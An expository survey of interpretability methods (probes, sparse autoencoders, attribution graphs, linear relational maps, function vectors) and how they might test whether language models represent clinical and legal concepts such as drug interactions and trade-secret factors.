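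Another control is to read the activation before the relevant information appears. In "A patient on simvastatin starts a course of clarithromycin", the activation at "simvastatin" can't depend on the second drug, which comes later. If a description of that activation mentions the interaction between the two drugs, it must be a guess. This control is especially useful for Concept Lens, because its search for candidates uses the whole question even when the activation comes from the beginning. In the barge case, the researcher would read the activation just before the sentence about the bargee being in hospital.

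Changing one fact is more informative than changing the whole subject, as the cloze pairs did. With Concept Lens, a researcher could fix the candidates "reduced clearance" and "increased clearance" and compare the original question with a version in which clarithromycin speeds up the enzyme. For the barge, the candidates could be "failure to take reasonable care" and "reasonable care despite absence", and the researcher could compare versions with and without a genuine excuse. The scores should change with the model's conclusion. This works less well for a trained decoder, which might read the excuse from the activation and draw its own conclusion about the owner.

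To rule that out, the target must be trained on a fact that the decoder wasn't trained on. Following PersonaQA, a researcher could train a copy of the target to treat an invented antibiotic as a CYP3A4 inhibitor, without mentioning simvastatin, and use a decoder trained on the original model. The question would give only the antibiotic's name. If the decoder reports reduced clearance for this antibiotic but not for an invented one that doesn't affect the enzyme, it can't have inferred the difference from the text. It might still have read "inhibits CYP3A4" from the activation and inferred the consequence, so the researcher should also ask about a drug whose breakdown by CYP3A4 is another invented fact taught only to the target.

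A similar test for reasonable care would teach the target an unusual standard, such as that an owner is at fault whenever a barge is unattended after dark, regardless of the reason. If the attendant left for hospital at night, a decoder relying on ordinary law would describe the owner as careful, while one that read the target's judgement should report fault. A failure would prove little, because the oracles recovered few of the invented facts in PersonaQA.

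## Can probes and sparse features detect clinical and legal concepts?

A decoder that writes free text can add details from its own knowledge of pharmacology or law that are missing from the activation. A probe starts without such knowledge, and the concept it detects doesn't have to be a word in the model's vocabulary, so "the eGFR is below 30" is as easy to probe for as "John Lennon". A probe's weak point is its training examples, because if the examples of a concept all use similar words, the probe may learn to detect those words instead of the concept.

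The other common approach starts without labels. It breaks each activation into sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers then work out what each feature means.

### How a feature gets its label

A model can represent more concepts than an activation has coordinates, so a single coordinate usually takes part in several of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these concepts. It converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, then rebuilds the activation from that list. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use a standard form:

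$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1.$$

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Renzulli and colleagues applied this to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. Their SAE turned 512 numbers into 8,192 features, with about 16 active for a typical image.

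Training doesn't name the features. With a language model, a researcher usually reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label. Renzulli and colleagues automated this for X-rays. They showed MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the images that most activated a feature and asked what the images had in common. To test each description, they had MedGemma use it to pick out the activating images from a set in which half were activating. Its accuracy was at least 70% for 21 features with distinct descriptions, but for only two coordinates of the original activation. The best description reached 82%, so even a good label can miss part of what activates a feature.

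A researcher who already has labelled texts can skip the description, measure how well each feature's strength separates texts with the concept from texts without it, and keep the feature that separates them best.

### Twenty-six factors in trade-secret law

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) did this for the 26 factors of CATO, a computer model of legal argument from the 1990s. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favors one side in a trade secrets dispute; it is an input to the judgement, not the judgement itself. For example, F6 is present if the plaintiff took security measures, which helps the plaintiff, and F19 if it took none, which helps the defendant. In the barge case, the equivalent factors would be the storm warning and the bargee's excuse.

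Real cases contain several factors at once, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences about one factor each. A second model checked each passage against all 26 factor definitions, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor (217 to 324 per factor) and 901 without any. Human labels matched the machine labels on 217 of the 220 passages checked.

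The researchers ran the passages through three small open models and averaged the activations over each passage at three depths. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the factor scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Linear probes on the full activations reached an AUC of 0.998 to 1.000 for every factor in every model, at the best of the three depths.

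Single features did nearly as well. The table shows the average AUC over all 26 factors at the middle depth.

| Model | Five random features | Best single feature | Best five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.551 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.578 | 0.950 | 0.986 |

The SAE for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features per layer, so a single feature can detect a factor nearly as well as the whole activation can. F14, the use of restricted materials, was the hardest factor to detect with a single feature. Its best single-feature AUC in Qwen3-1.7B was 0.861, which rose to 0.970 with five features.

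However, a much simpler classifier that never saw the models' activations also had a nearly perfect AUC. Zhang and Ashley trained it on TF-IDF scores, which count the words and adjacent word pairs in a passage and give more weight to rare ones. The probes could therefore have succeeded just by recovering words from the activations. Passages about the same factor tend to share phrases. Zhang and Ashley print four passages about F19 to show how varied the corpus is, and three of them mention "a shared drive with no access controls".

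The comparison with random features doesn't solve this problem, because a feature that responded to the phrase "access controls" would also beat random ones. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that the probe results don't separate a factor from the wording that expresses it, and they call the study a proof of concept. The models may well have learned the legal concepts, but the scores would be much the same if they hadn't.

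### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task, the usual safeguard for probes, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. It supplies the random labels used to calculate selectivity. The original examples concern parts of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without using anything about its role in the sentence. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "walk" might be tagged as an adjective everywhere. A probe that does well on these tags must be memorising words.

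This control works because the same words recur in the test set. If the random labels belonged to whole passages, no probe could predict them for new passages, so the control probe would fail even if the real probe were only matching phrases. For Zhang and Ashley's corpus, a researcher could instead assign random labels to stock phrases. If a probe can learn arbitrary labels for phrases such as "no access controls" and "signed an agreement", it could also be matching phrases when the labels are real.

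However, low selectivity can come from the activations rather than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 percentage points below its score on the real ones, even though other tests in the paper had suggested that this probe added little of its own. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about a random task. An activation normally encodes which word it belongs to, which is all a probe needs to look up the word's random tag.

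A more targeted control holds the suspected shortcut constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned something besides position.

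The same idea would work for legal passages if the researcher shuffled labels only among passages with the same wording. But that requires passages with the same wording but different legal factors.

### Could be reverse-engineered, or was?

Factor F16 is present if somebody could learn the plaintiff's information by reverse engineering (taking the product apart), and F25 is present if the defendant actually did so. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature for both factors was number 20148 in layer 7, with an AUC of 0.958 for F16 and 0.951 for F25. In the other two models, the two factors had different best features.

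A high AUC for F25 doesn't show that the feature can tell the two factors apart, because passages about F16 make up only about 3% to 4% of the negative examples. Suppose a readout ranked every F25 passage above all the other negatives but could only guess between F25 and F16. Its AUC would still be about

$$0.965 \times 1 + 0.035 \times 0.5 \approx 0.98.$$

The full probes scored at least 0.998, so they must have separated the two factors in most cases. They could have done so by detecting words like "could" and "did".

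To rule that out, a researcher could write passages like these about two companies, Orwin and Pell:

- Orwin is the defendant. Orwin took the valve apart and learned its design. Pell could have done so but never did.
- Orwin is the defendant. Pell took the valve apart and learned its design. Orwin could have done so but never did.

The design was open to reverse engineering in both passages, so F16 is present in both. F25 is present only in the first, where the defendant took the valve apart. In half of the passages, Pell would be the defendant instead. Each word and word pair would then appear equally often with and without F25, and a linear classifier trained on those words and pairs could do no better than chance. A linear probe on the activations could succeed only if the model had connected the defendant with the company that took the valve apart. The order of the sentences should also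 vary, or the probe might rely on whether the first two open with the same name.

Zhang and Ashley suggest similar contrasts for future work, such as security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff. The same kind of test could use a drug interaction. One passage would state that an invented drug A inhibits the enzyme that breaks down drug B, and the other would swap the two names. Each passage's label would be whether the level of B rises.

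### Cut-offs, drug classes and organ systems

Probing for a threshold involves another difficulty, because the probe can supply the cut-off itself. Suppose an activation encodes a patient's eGFR, $x$, along a direction $u$, so that $u \cdot h = x$. A linear probe can then compute

$$30 - u \cdot h,$$

which is positive exactly when the eGFR is below 30. The probe would be perfectly accurate even if the model had never compared the number with anything. As a control, the researcher could train the same kind of probe with the cut-off at 27 or 33. If all of these work equally well, the results show only that the model has encoded the number. If 30 works noticeably better, the model may be treating it as a boundary.

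*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) provides some evidence of such a boundary for age. The study used UMAP to project Llama 3.3 70B's activations onto two dimensions for sentences such as "He is 20 years old", with ages from 1 to 100. The projected activations mostly changed smoothly with age, but at layer 37 they jumped between 17 and 18. UMAP can create gaps in continuous data, so a probe on the original activations would be a useful check. The model could also have learned from ordinary text that 18-year-olds are adults, without comparing any numbers. For metformin, a researcher could look for a jump between 29 and 30 and test whether it grows when the prompt mentions the drug.

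Marinescu and colleagues also examined whether drugs with the same mechanism of action lie close together. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are compact and well separated, and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer scored 0.07 ± 0.08 for drugs grouped by mechanism and 0.19 ± 0.13 for drugs grouped by medical specialty. Six medical models also scored higher for specialty, but groups of both kinds overlapped heavily and the uncertainty was large.

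If specialty dominates, drugs that inhibit CYP3A4 would be scattered, since clarithromycin treats infections and verapamil treats high blood pressure. The model could still have a direction for this effect despite a low silhouette score, because a probe can easily detect a small shift along one direction even if that shift has little influence on the overall distances between drugs.

The largest of these medical studies, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), tested eleven open models on much broader categories. It used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, which professional coders had already classified for billing, and grouped them into 17 disease chapters, such as circulatory and respiratory disease. At its best depth, a single SAE feature identified a chapter with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. Probes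 on the full activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

They also tested whether the features responded only to disease names. In the Qwen models, full notes from a chapter activated all ten of that chapter's best features. A diagnosis by itself, such as "acute myocardial infarction", activated an average of only 2.0 to 2.7, and full notes from a neighboring chapter activated only 0.3 to 0.6. So the features respond to more than a name and are fairly specific to their chapter. But they could still be responding to other words typical of a heart patient's notes, the problem that the TF-IDF classifier revealed in the legal study. Also, "circulatory disease" is a topic, like "negligence", rather than a step in reasoning.

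### The preeclampsia case

Features are more informative when researchers can trace how they affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model from 2024. They trained about 30 million sparse features to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it takes as input. For a given prompt, they kept the original attention patterns and added error terms to make up for what the features missed. To build an attribution graph, they then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak contributions, and grouped related features by hand.

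The medical example describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are mildly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances". Its other leading candidate was proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

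The model activated features for preeclampsia, although the word wasn't in the prompt. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, others to discussions of the condition's symptoms. In the graph, features for the patient's condition fed into the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributed most, then blood pressure, then the remaining findings. The preeclampsia features then fed into features for visual problems and proteinuria. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, the main alternative diagnosis, were active at the same time.

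To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for the associated symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce such a sensible alternative. The experiment gives better evidence than a probe can, because it shows what activates the step and that the answer depends on it. One reservation is that the paper suppresses features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which does more than remove them.

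The example is also easy because preeclampsia is a named entity, much like John Lennon, though the model has to infer it from several findings instead of one. The graph doesn't show whether the model represents how the disease raises blood pressure or disturbs vision. A link between the features for pregnancy and preeclampsia could reflect medical understanding or just how often the two appear together.

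The blood-pressure features come closer to representing a threshold, since the prompt gives only the numbers and the model activates features for *elevated* pressure. Doctors generally treat 140/90 as the limit in pregnancy, but the prompt's reading of 162/98 is well above this, so the features might respond to any large reading. Comparing their activation at 138/88 and 142/92 would show whether it changes at the limit.

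Weighing one possibility against another was harder to trace. In another of the paper's examples, a 45-year-old man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain, which helps to distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or had asked about chest pain because a sudden loss of blood flow is life-threatening. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes.

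### Encoded and used

Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide the clearest clinical evidence that a concept can be readable in layers where changing it has little effect on the model's answer. They built a direction for each disease chapter from its SAE features and added it to the activation at the last token while the model chose a chapter from a lettered list. At the best layer and strength, this raised the probability of the right letter by 4.1 to 7.8 percentage points in the five Qwen-family models. In Qwen3-8B, the chapters were about equally readable at most depths, but adding the direction had more than ten times as much effect in the most responsive layers as at other depths.

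The effects were much weaker in the six Gemma-family models, at 0.1 to 1.9 points. The confidence interval included zero for two of these models, and the direction did no better than random directions for two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all eleven models use the concepts, which seems too strong for the Gemma family. Even the Qwen results show only that the models respond when somebody adds the direction, not how much they relied on it beforehand.

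Research on individual neurons starts at the other end, with what a model needs to get the right answer. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, scored each neuron by

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is now the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct answer. The score estimates how much this probability would fall if the neuron were silent. The researchers averaged the scores over training questions and set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero. They did this in seven models and on seven tests, three of them about Chinese, US and Swiss law. Accuracy usually fell close to zero. On the US legal test, Llama 3.1 8B went from 53.4% to 0%.

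Such a collapse is hard to interpret as a loss of legal knowledge. Another test, on physical common sense, offers two answers per question, so guessing would get about half right. Qwen3-8B fell from 78.8% to 0% on it, which suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a usable form. Onami and colleagues also report that silencing random neurons, their control, left accuracy almost unchanged, but on the Swiss legal test it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 14.2% to 43.6% and lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 39.8% to 7.4%.

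A further experiment left out the neurons that were important for all seven tests. Silencing the remaining neurons important for a given test then mainly reduced performance on that test. The three legal tests shared relatively many neurons, and in three models accuracy showed a weak tendency to fall on all three together. But in several models the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for a medical exam. The study identifies parts that the models need for legal questions, but it doesn't show whether those parts encode a rule, a factor or the format of an exam. Zhang and Ashley, by contrast, show which label a feature predicts but not whether the model needs that feature.

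Combining the two kinds of evidence is harder when a model has several ways to reach an answer. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is normal in language models. On their account, parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to an answer, different combinations can be enough to produce it, and weaker mechanisms can override sound ones. If a researcher suppresses the comparison with 30, an association between severe kidney disease and stopping metformin could keep the advice unchanged, much like the backup components that complicate activation patching. A correct comparison might also be readable in a model that still gives the wrong advice because another mechanism outweighs it.

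Zhang and Ashley propose suppressing or amplifying the features they found to test whether the model's output depends on them. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppressing feature 20148 would affect the readouts for both F16 and F25. If the model then stopped siding with the defendant, a researcher couldn't tell whether it had relied on what the defendant did or on what anybody could have done.

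## Can a relation be read as a linear map?

Probes and sparse features detect a concept, such as a disease or a legal factor, but a drug mechanism is a relation between things. For example, clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, and CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin. Each of these facts can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (clarithromycin, inhibits, CYP3A4). If a model computes the object from the subject in a simple enough way, a researcher could write that step as a formula and study the relation itself.

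In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues found a linear formula for many everyday relations. They adapted Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton's 2001 idea of representing each relation as a matrix.

### From Miles Davis to the trumpet

Suppose the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in one of the earlier layers, and let $o$ be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute $o = F(s)$, where $F$ is highly nonlinear. A linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces $F$ with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

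$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta\, W_r\, s + b_r.$$

To estimate the map for a relation $r$, Hernandez and colleagues took eight examples of it, calculated the Jacobian $J_i$ of $F$ at each subject $s_i$, and averaged:

$$W_r = \text{mean}_i\, J_i, \qquad b_r = \text{mean}_i\,\big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big].$$

This is the average of eight tangent-line approximations. The J-lens also averages Jacobians, but over general text instead of examples of one relation. The averaged slope $W_r$ was too shallow. In the four relations with a reported error, the model's output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between two subjects as $W_r$ predicted. The factor $\beta$, set to 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for this.

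LRE accuracy is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own. Hernandez and colleagues compared only the first token of each answer and used only facts that the model got right. Accuracy exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations they tested in GPT-J, but it varied widely between relations. They also used the map to change the model's answers, and the last column shows how often this worked.

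| Relation | Possible answers | LRE accuracy | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Substance to phase of matter | 3 | 87% | 97% |
| Task to tool | 51 | 29% | 76% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The 87% for phases of matter is less impressive than it looks because there are only three possible answers. The worst results were for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. There are far fewer drug-metabolizing enzymes than chief executives, so relations whose answers are enzymes might do better.

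The editing test asks whether the part of the activation that the map reads affects the answer. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers took the final activation $o'$ from a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and used the map in reverse to calculate the change needed in the activation for Miles Davis:

$$\Delta s = W_r^{\dagger}\,(o' - o).$$

Here $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of $W_r$. The edits worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with the one for Cat Stevens. This is good evidence that the model uses this information to answer a direct question about the relation, but it doesn't show that the model uses it when the relation is a hidden step in a longer question. Hernandez and colleagues list multi-hop reasoning, logical inference and numerical relations among the things they didn't test.

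The map can also recover a fact that the model encodes but doesn't output. In one experiment, each prompt contained a false sentence twice, such as one naming Oslo as the capital of England, and then the start of the same sentence. GPT-J almost always completed it with the same falsehood. When the researchers applied the map to the activation at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. A similar map might show that a model still encodes which enzyme clarithromycin inhibits even when its advice about the drug is wrong.

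### Relations or properties?

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, give two reasons to doubt that the model handles each relation in its own way, as a separate map for each would suggest. They trained their maps directly on subjects and objects and scored them against the true object instead of the model's answer, so their accuracies aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

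Their first reason is that the maps compress very well. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers, but Christ and colleagues generated all of them from a tensor network, a set of small linked arrays, with fewer than a million. The compressed maps still outperformed maps estimated from Jacobians, which averaged 41%. The maps do less well on new subjects, averaging 42% across a larger set of 79 relations, against 30% for always giving the relation's most common answer.

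The second reason comes from cross-evaluation, in which the researchers applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. If $f_j$ is the map for relation $j$, the entry in row $j$ and column $l$ of the resulting table is

$$F_{j,l} = \text{accuracy of } f_j \text{ on the subjects and objects of relation } l.$$

Several off-diagonal entries exceeded 0.7, whereas only the diagonal would be high if every map were specific to its relation. Related relations formed blocks. For instance, relations whose answer is a country could often share a map, whether or not the subject was a landmark. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", and found similar blocks in two other models.

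Some of this overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a degree or a character trait scored around 65% on each other's subjects, but there are only two likely answers. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "fastest" begins with the same token as "fast". "Country of this landmark" and "country of this food" may also be the same relation. A more demanding test would use two relations that give different answers for the same subject.

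### Where the relation is

Two papers from 2026 help to explain what the subject's activation contributes and what the relation adds. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. Each subject's vector became roughly a sum of its answers,

$$s \approx \sum_r M_r\, a_r(s),$$

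where $a_r(s)$ is the vector for the subject's answer under relation $r$, and $M_r$ determines how the subject's vector stores it. The MLP then selected the answer that the question asked for. When the researchers froze the MLP and built new subject vectors for a fresh set of random facts, the model answered many of them correctly without retraining. The MLP had therefore learned to select and had not simply memorised the facts.

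When the vectors were too short to keep the answers apart, 78% to 84% of the models' errors gave an answer that was for the right subject but the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. For a drug, the equivalent error would be naming the enzyme that breaks it down when asked which enzyme it inhibits.

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. On a set of Wikipedia facts, linear maps from the subject's activation correctly predicted the answer's first token in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't intervene on these models, so the result shows that the answers are encoded but not that the models select them in the same way.

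Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that, without using the relation, they could estimate how accurate an LRE would be. They adapted the J-lens to one type of entity at a time and applied it to prompts such as "France is known for". They then checked how highly it ranked the model's answers to questions about each relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with LRE accuracy at $\rho = 0.74$ in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and at between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. The plain logit lens predicted LRE accuracy slightly better than the J-lens in GPT-J and Mistral 7B, and clearly better in Qwen3 8B.

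If this pattern holds for drugs, a map would work best for whatever a drug is best known for. A model might associate clarithromycin with infections and simvastatin with cholesterol more strongly than it associates either drug with an enzyme. LRE accuracy in OLMo was also higher for relations whose objects appeared more often in the training text ($\rho = 0.57$), which is another disadvantage for a name like "CYP3A4".

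Rohweder and colleagues also split each map into a constant and a part that depends on the country. They chose 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, so that the two relations had different answers. The complete capital map got 12 of the 22 right. Combining its constant with the country-dependent part of the largest-city map still gave 12 capitals. The opposite combination gave 8 largest cities, compared with 12 for the complete largest-city map. The constants alone gave no correct answers.

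In this small test, the constant determined which relation the map applied, and the matrix supplied information about the country that was useful for both relations. This qualifies the conclusion of Christ and colleagues, because two maps can have nearly interchangeable matrices and still give different answers. The division may not hold for every kind of relation, since *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that a matrix without a constant did nearly as well as the full LRE for relations between word forms.

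### Three relations that lead to the same enzyme

"Is metabolised by", "inhibits" and "induces" can all link a drug to the enzyme CYP3A4. A drug that inhibits the enzyme raises simvastatin levels, one that induces it lowers them, and one that the enzyme only breaks down may do neither. A map could therefore return the right enzyme without distinguishing a dangerous combination from a harmless one.

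Cross-evaluation could reveal this. The test below is a proposal with invented numbers. A researcher would list drugs for each of the three relations, estimate a map from eight drugs on each list, and apply every map to the remaining drugs on all three lists. The lists have to include several enzymes, because if CYP3A4 were always the answer, a map with $W_r = 0$ and a constant that produces "CYP3A4" would score 100% everywhere.

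Suppose the "inhibits" map scores 75% on the "is metabolised by" list. It may be returning whichever enzyme the model associates with the drug. If so, it would return CYP3A4 for simvastatin. Cross-evaluation would count this as correct because CYP3A4 metabolises simvastatin, but it would be wrong as an answer to what simvastatin inhibits. However, an LRE always has a top token, so it has no natural way to return "nothing", and this error might reflect the method more than the model.

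Drugs with two different answers avoid that problem, as the 22 countries did. The researcher would select drugs that inhibit one enzyme but are broken down by another. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Map and the enzyme it returns | Maps separate the relations | Maps return an associated enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| "Is metabolised by" map returns the enzyme that breaks the drug down | 80% | 60% |
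| "Is metabolised by" map returns the enzyme the drug inhibits | 10% | 30% |
| "Inhibits" map returns the enzyme that breaks the drug down | 10% | 60% |
| "Inhibits" map returns the enzyme the drug inhibits | 80% | 30% |

In the last column, both maps give the same answer for every drug. That answer can be right for only one of the two relations, so if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the maps' accuracies on their own relations,

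$$a_1 + a_2 \leq 100\%.$$

The middle column totals 160%, and any total above 100% means that the maps give different answers for at least some drugs. The researcher would repeat the comparison with drugs that inhibit one enzyme and induce another, because confusing inhibition with induction would reverse the predicted effect on simvastatin.

First-token scoring could invalidate this test. Rohweder and colleagues found that when asked where people had studied, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, which the standard method can count as correct even though it doesn't identify the university. "CYP3A4" and "CYP2D6" may also share a first token. Ending the prompt with "CYP" would make the model predict the part that differs, though some tokenizers might still give CYP2D6 and CYP2C9 the same next token.

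Even a perfect score for the "inhibits" map would show only that the enzyme can be read from the drug's activation once somebody has specified the relation. It wouldn't show that the model selected that relation by itself, because the prompt used to estimate the map contains the word "inhibits", whereas the question about the patient on simvastatin doesn't mention inhibition.

The editing test could help close the gap. The researcher would use the "inhibits" map to change clarithromycin's activation so that the model outputs CYP2D6 instead of CYP3A4 as the enzyme the drug inhibits, then ask the original question about the patient. If the model uses the inhibition of CYP3A4, the warning about muscle damage should weaken. The edit shouldn't change the model's answers about which enzyme breaks clarithromycin down or what the drug treats. But the edit depends only on the map's matrix. If the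 "inhibits" and "is metabolised by" maps have nearly the same matrix, as the maps for capitals and largest cities seem to, the edit could change both relations. A weaker warning would then not show which relation the model used.

### What the method needs

An LRE requires a subject at a known position, an object with a name and a relation that stays the same across examples. "Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4" fits reasonably well. "Clarithromycin inhibits the clearance of" is harder because many drugs could complete the sentence. Hernandez and colleagues consider only the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, so the map might return one statin and no information about the others.

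In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) relax the first two requirements. Their subjects are whole sentences of up to 250 characters, and their objects are short lists of possible answers, such as "past", "present" and "future". They train a linear map to predict, from the activation for a sentence alone, the probabilities the model would give those answers if asked about the sentence. In both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the map closely matched the model's answers about tense and truthfulness.

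LREs matched the model comparably well only for truthfulness. Valer and colleagues conclude that LREs miss some linear relations, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because their own map was trained on thousands of sentences and the LREs needed a different prompt. Results for truthfulness in Gemma also changed substantially depending on whether the question was worded for the answers "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No", while those in Llama hardly changed.

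A linear map can match the model's answers without those answers being right. When asked whether a sentence was subjective, Llama did slightly worse than a classifier that always gave the most common label, yet the map still predicted Llama's answers fairly well.

In principle, the same method could take a short summary of the barge case as its subject and "careless" or "not careless" as its objects. A successful map would show that the verdict can be read from the summary's activation, much as a probe would, but not how the model weighed the facts. An affine map can't do all of that weighing, because it only adds, whereas Hand's formula multiplies the probability of an accident by the damage. If the map still predicted the model's verdicts when both varied, the model might have multiplied the two before producing that activation or stored them as logarithms, and the map couldn't show which.

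## Do function vectors carry a relation apart from its wording?

A linear map can read a relation only after a prompt puts it into words, such as "clarithromycin inhibits". A function vector comes from prompts that show a relation without naming it. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a language model has to infer from the examples that it should write an opposite, and usually answers "dirty". Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few parts of the model carry the inferred task, and that adding their outputs together gives a vector that can trigger the same task in other prompts.

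### From example pairs to a vector

Each layer has several attention heads, and each head adds its own vector to the activation. GPT-J has 448 heads. Todd and colleagues ran many prompts for each task and recorded every head's output at the last token. We write $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for the mean output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$.

To find out which heads matter, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a relation ("hot: small, big: cold, clean:"). They then replaced one head's output with its mean from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose. If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, the head's causal indirect effect is

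$$P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big).$$

Suppose the shuffled prompt gives "dirty" a probability of 5%, and replacing one head's output raises it to 12%. The effect is 7 percentage points. The mean over all prompts and tasks is the head's average indirect effect. The function vector is the sum of the mean outputs of the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads that score highest:

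$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

For GPT-J, $\mathcal{A}$ has ten heads. The same ten are used for every task, and only their mean outputs differ between tasks. To use the vector, a researcher adds it to the activation at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. If the new prompt is just "fast:", the model should answer "slow".

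On prompts without examples, the vector raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. These figures include only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

The vector also works in prompts worded very differently from the ones it came from. GPT-J never completed "When I think of x, I usually" with an antonym without the antonym vector, but did so in 61.1% of cases with it. With the vector, GPT-J also gave an antonym in 52.7% of cases after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where a synonym would be correct.

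In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested wording more systematically, with eight templates for each of 12 tasks in six models. The vector was simpler, the mean activation after examples minus the mean without them. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the best tasks fell by less than 0.10 when a vector from one template was used in another. However, every template contained a keyword for the task, such as "opposite" or "capital", so the vector may only have strengthened an instruction already there.

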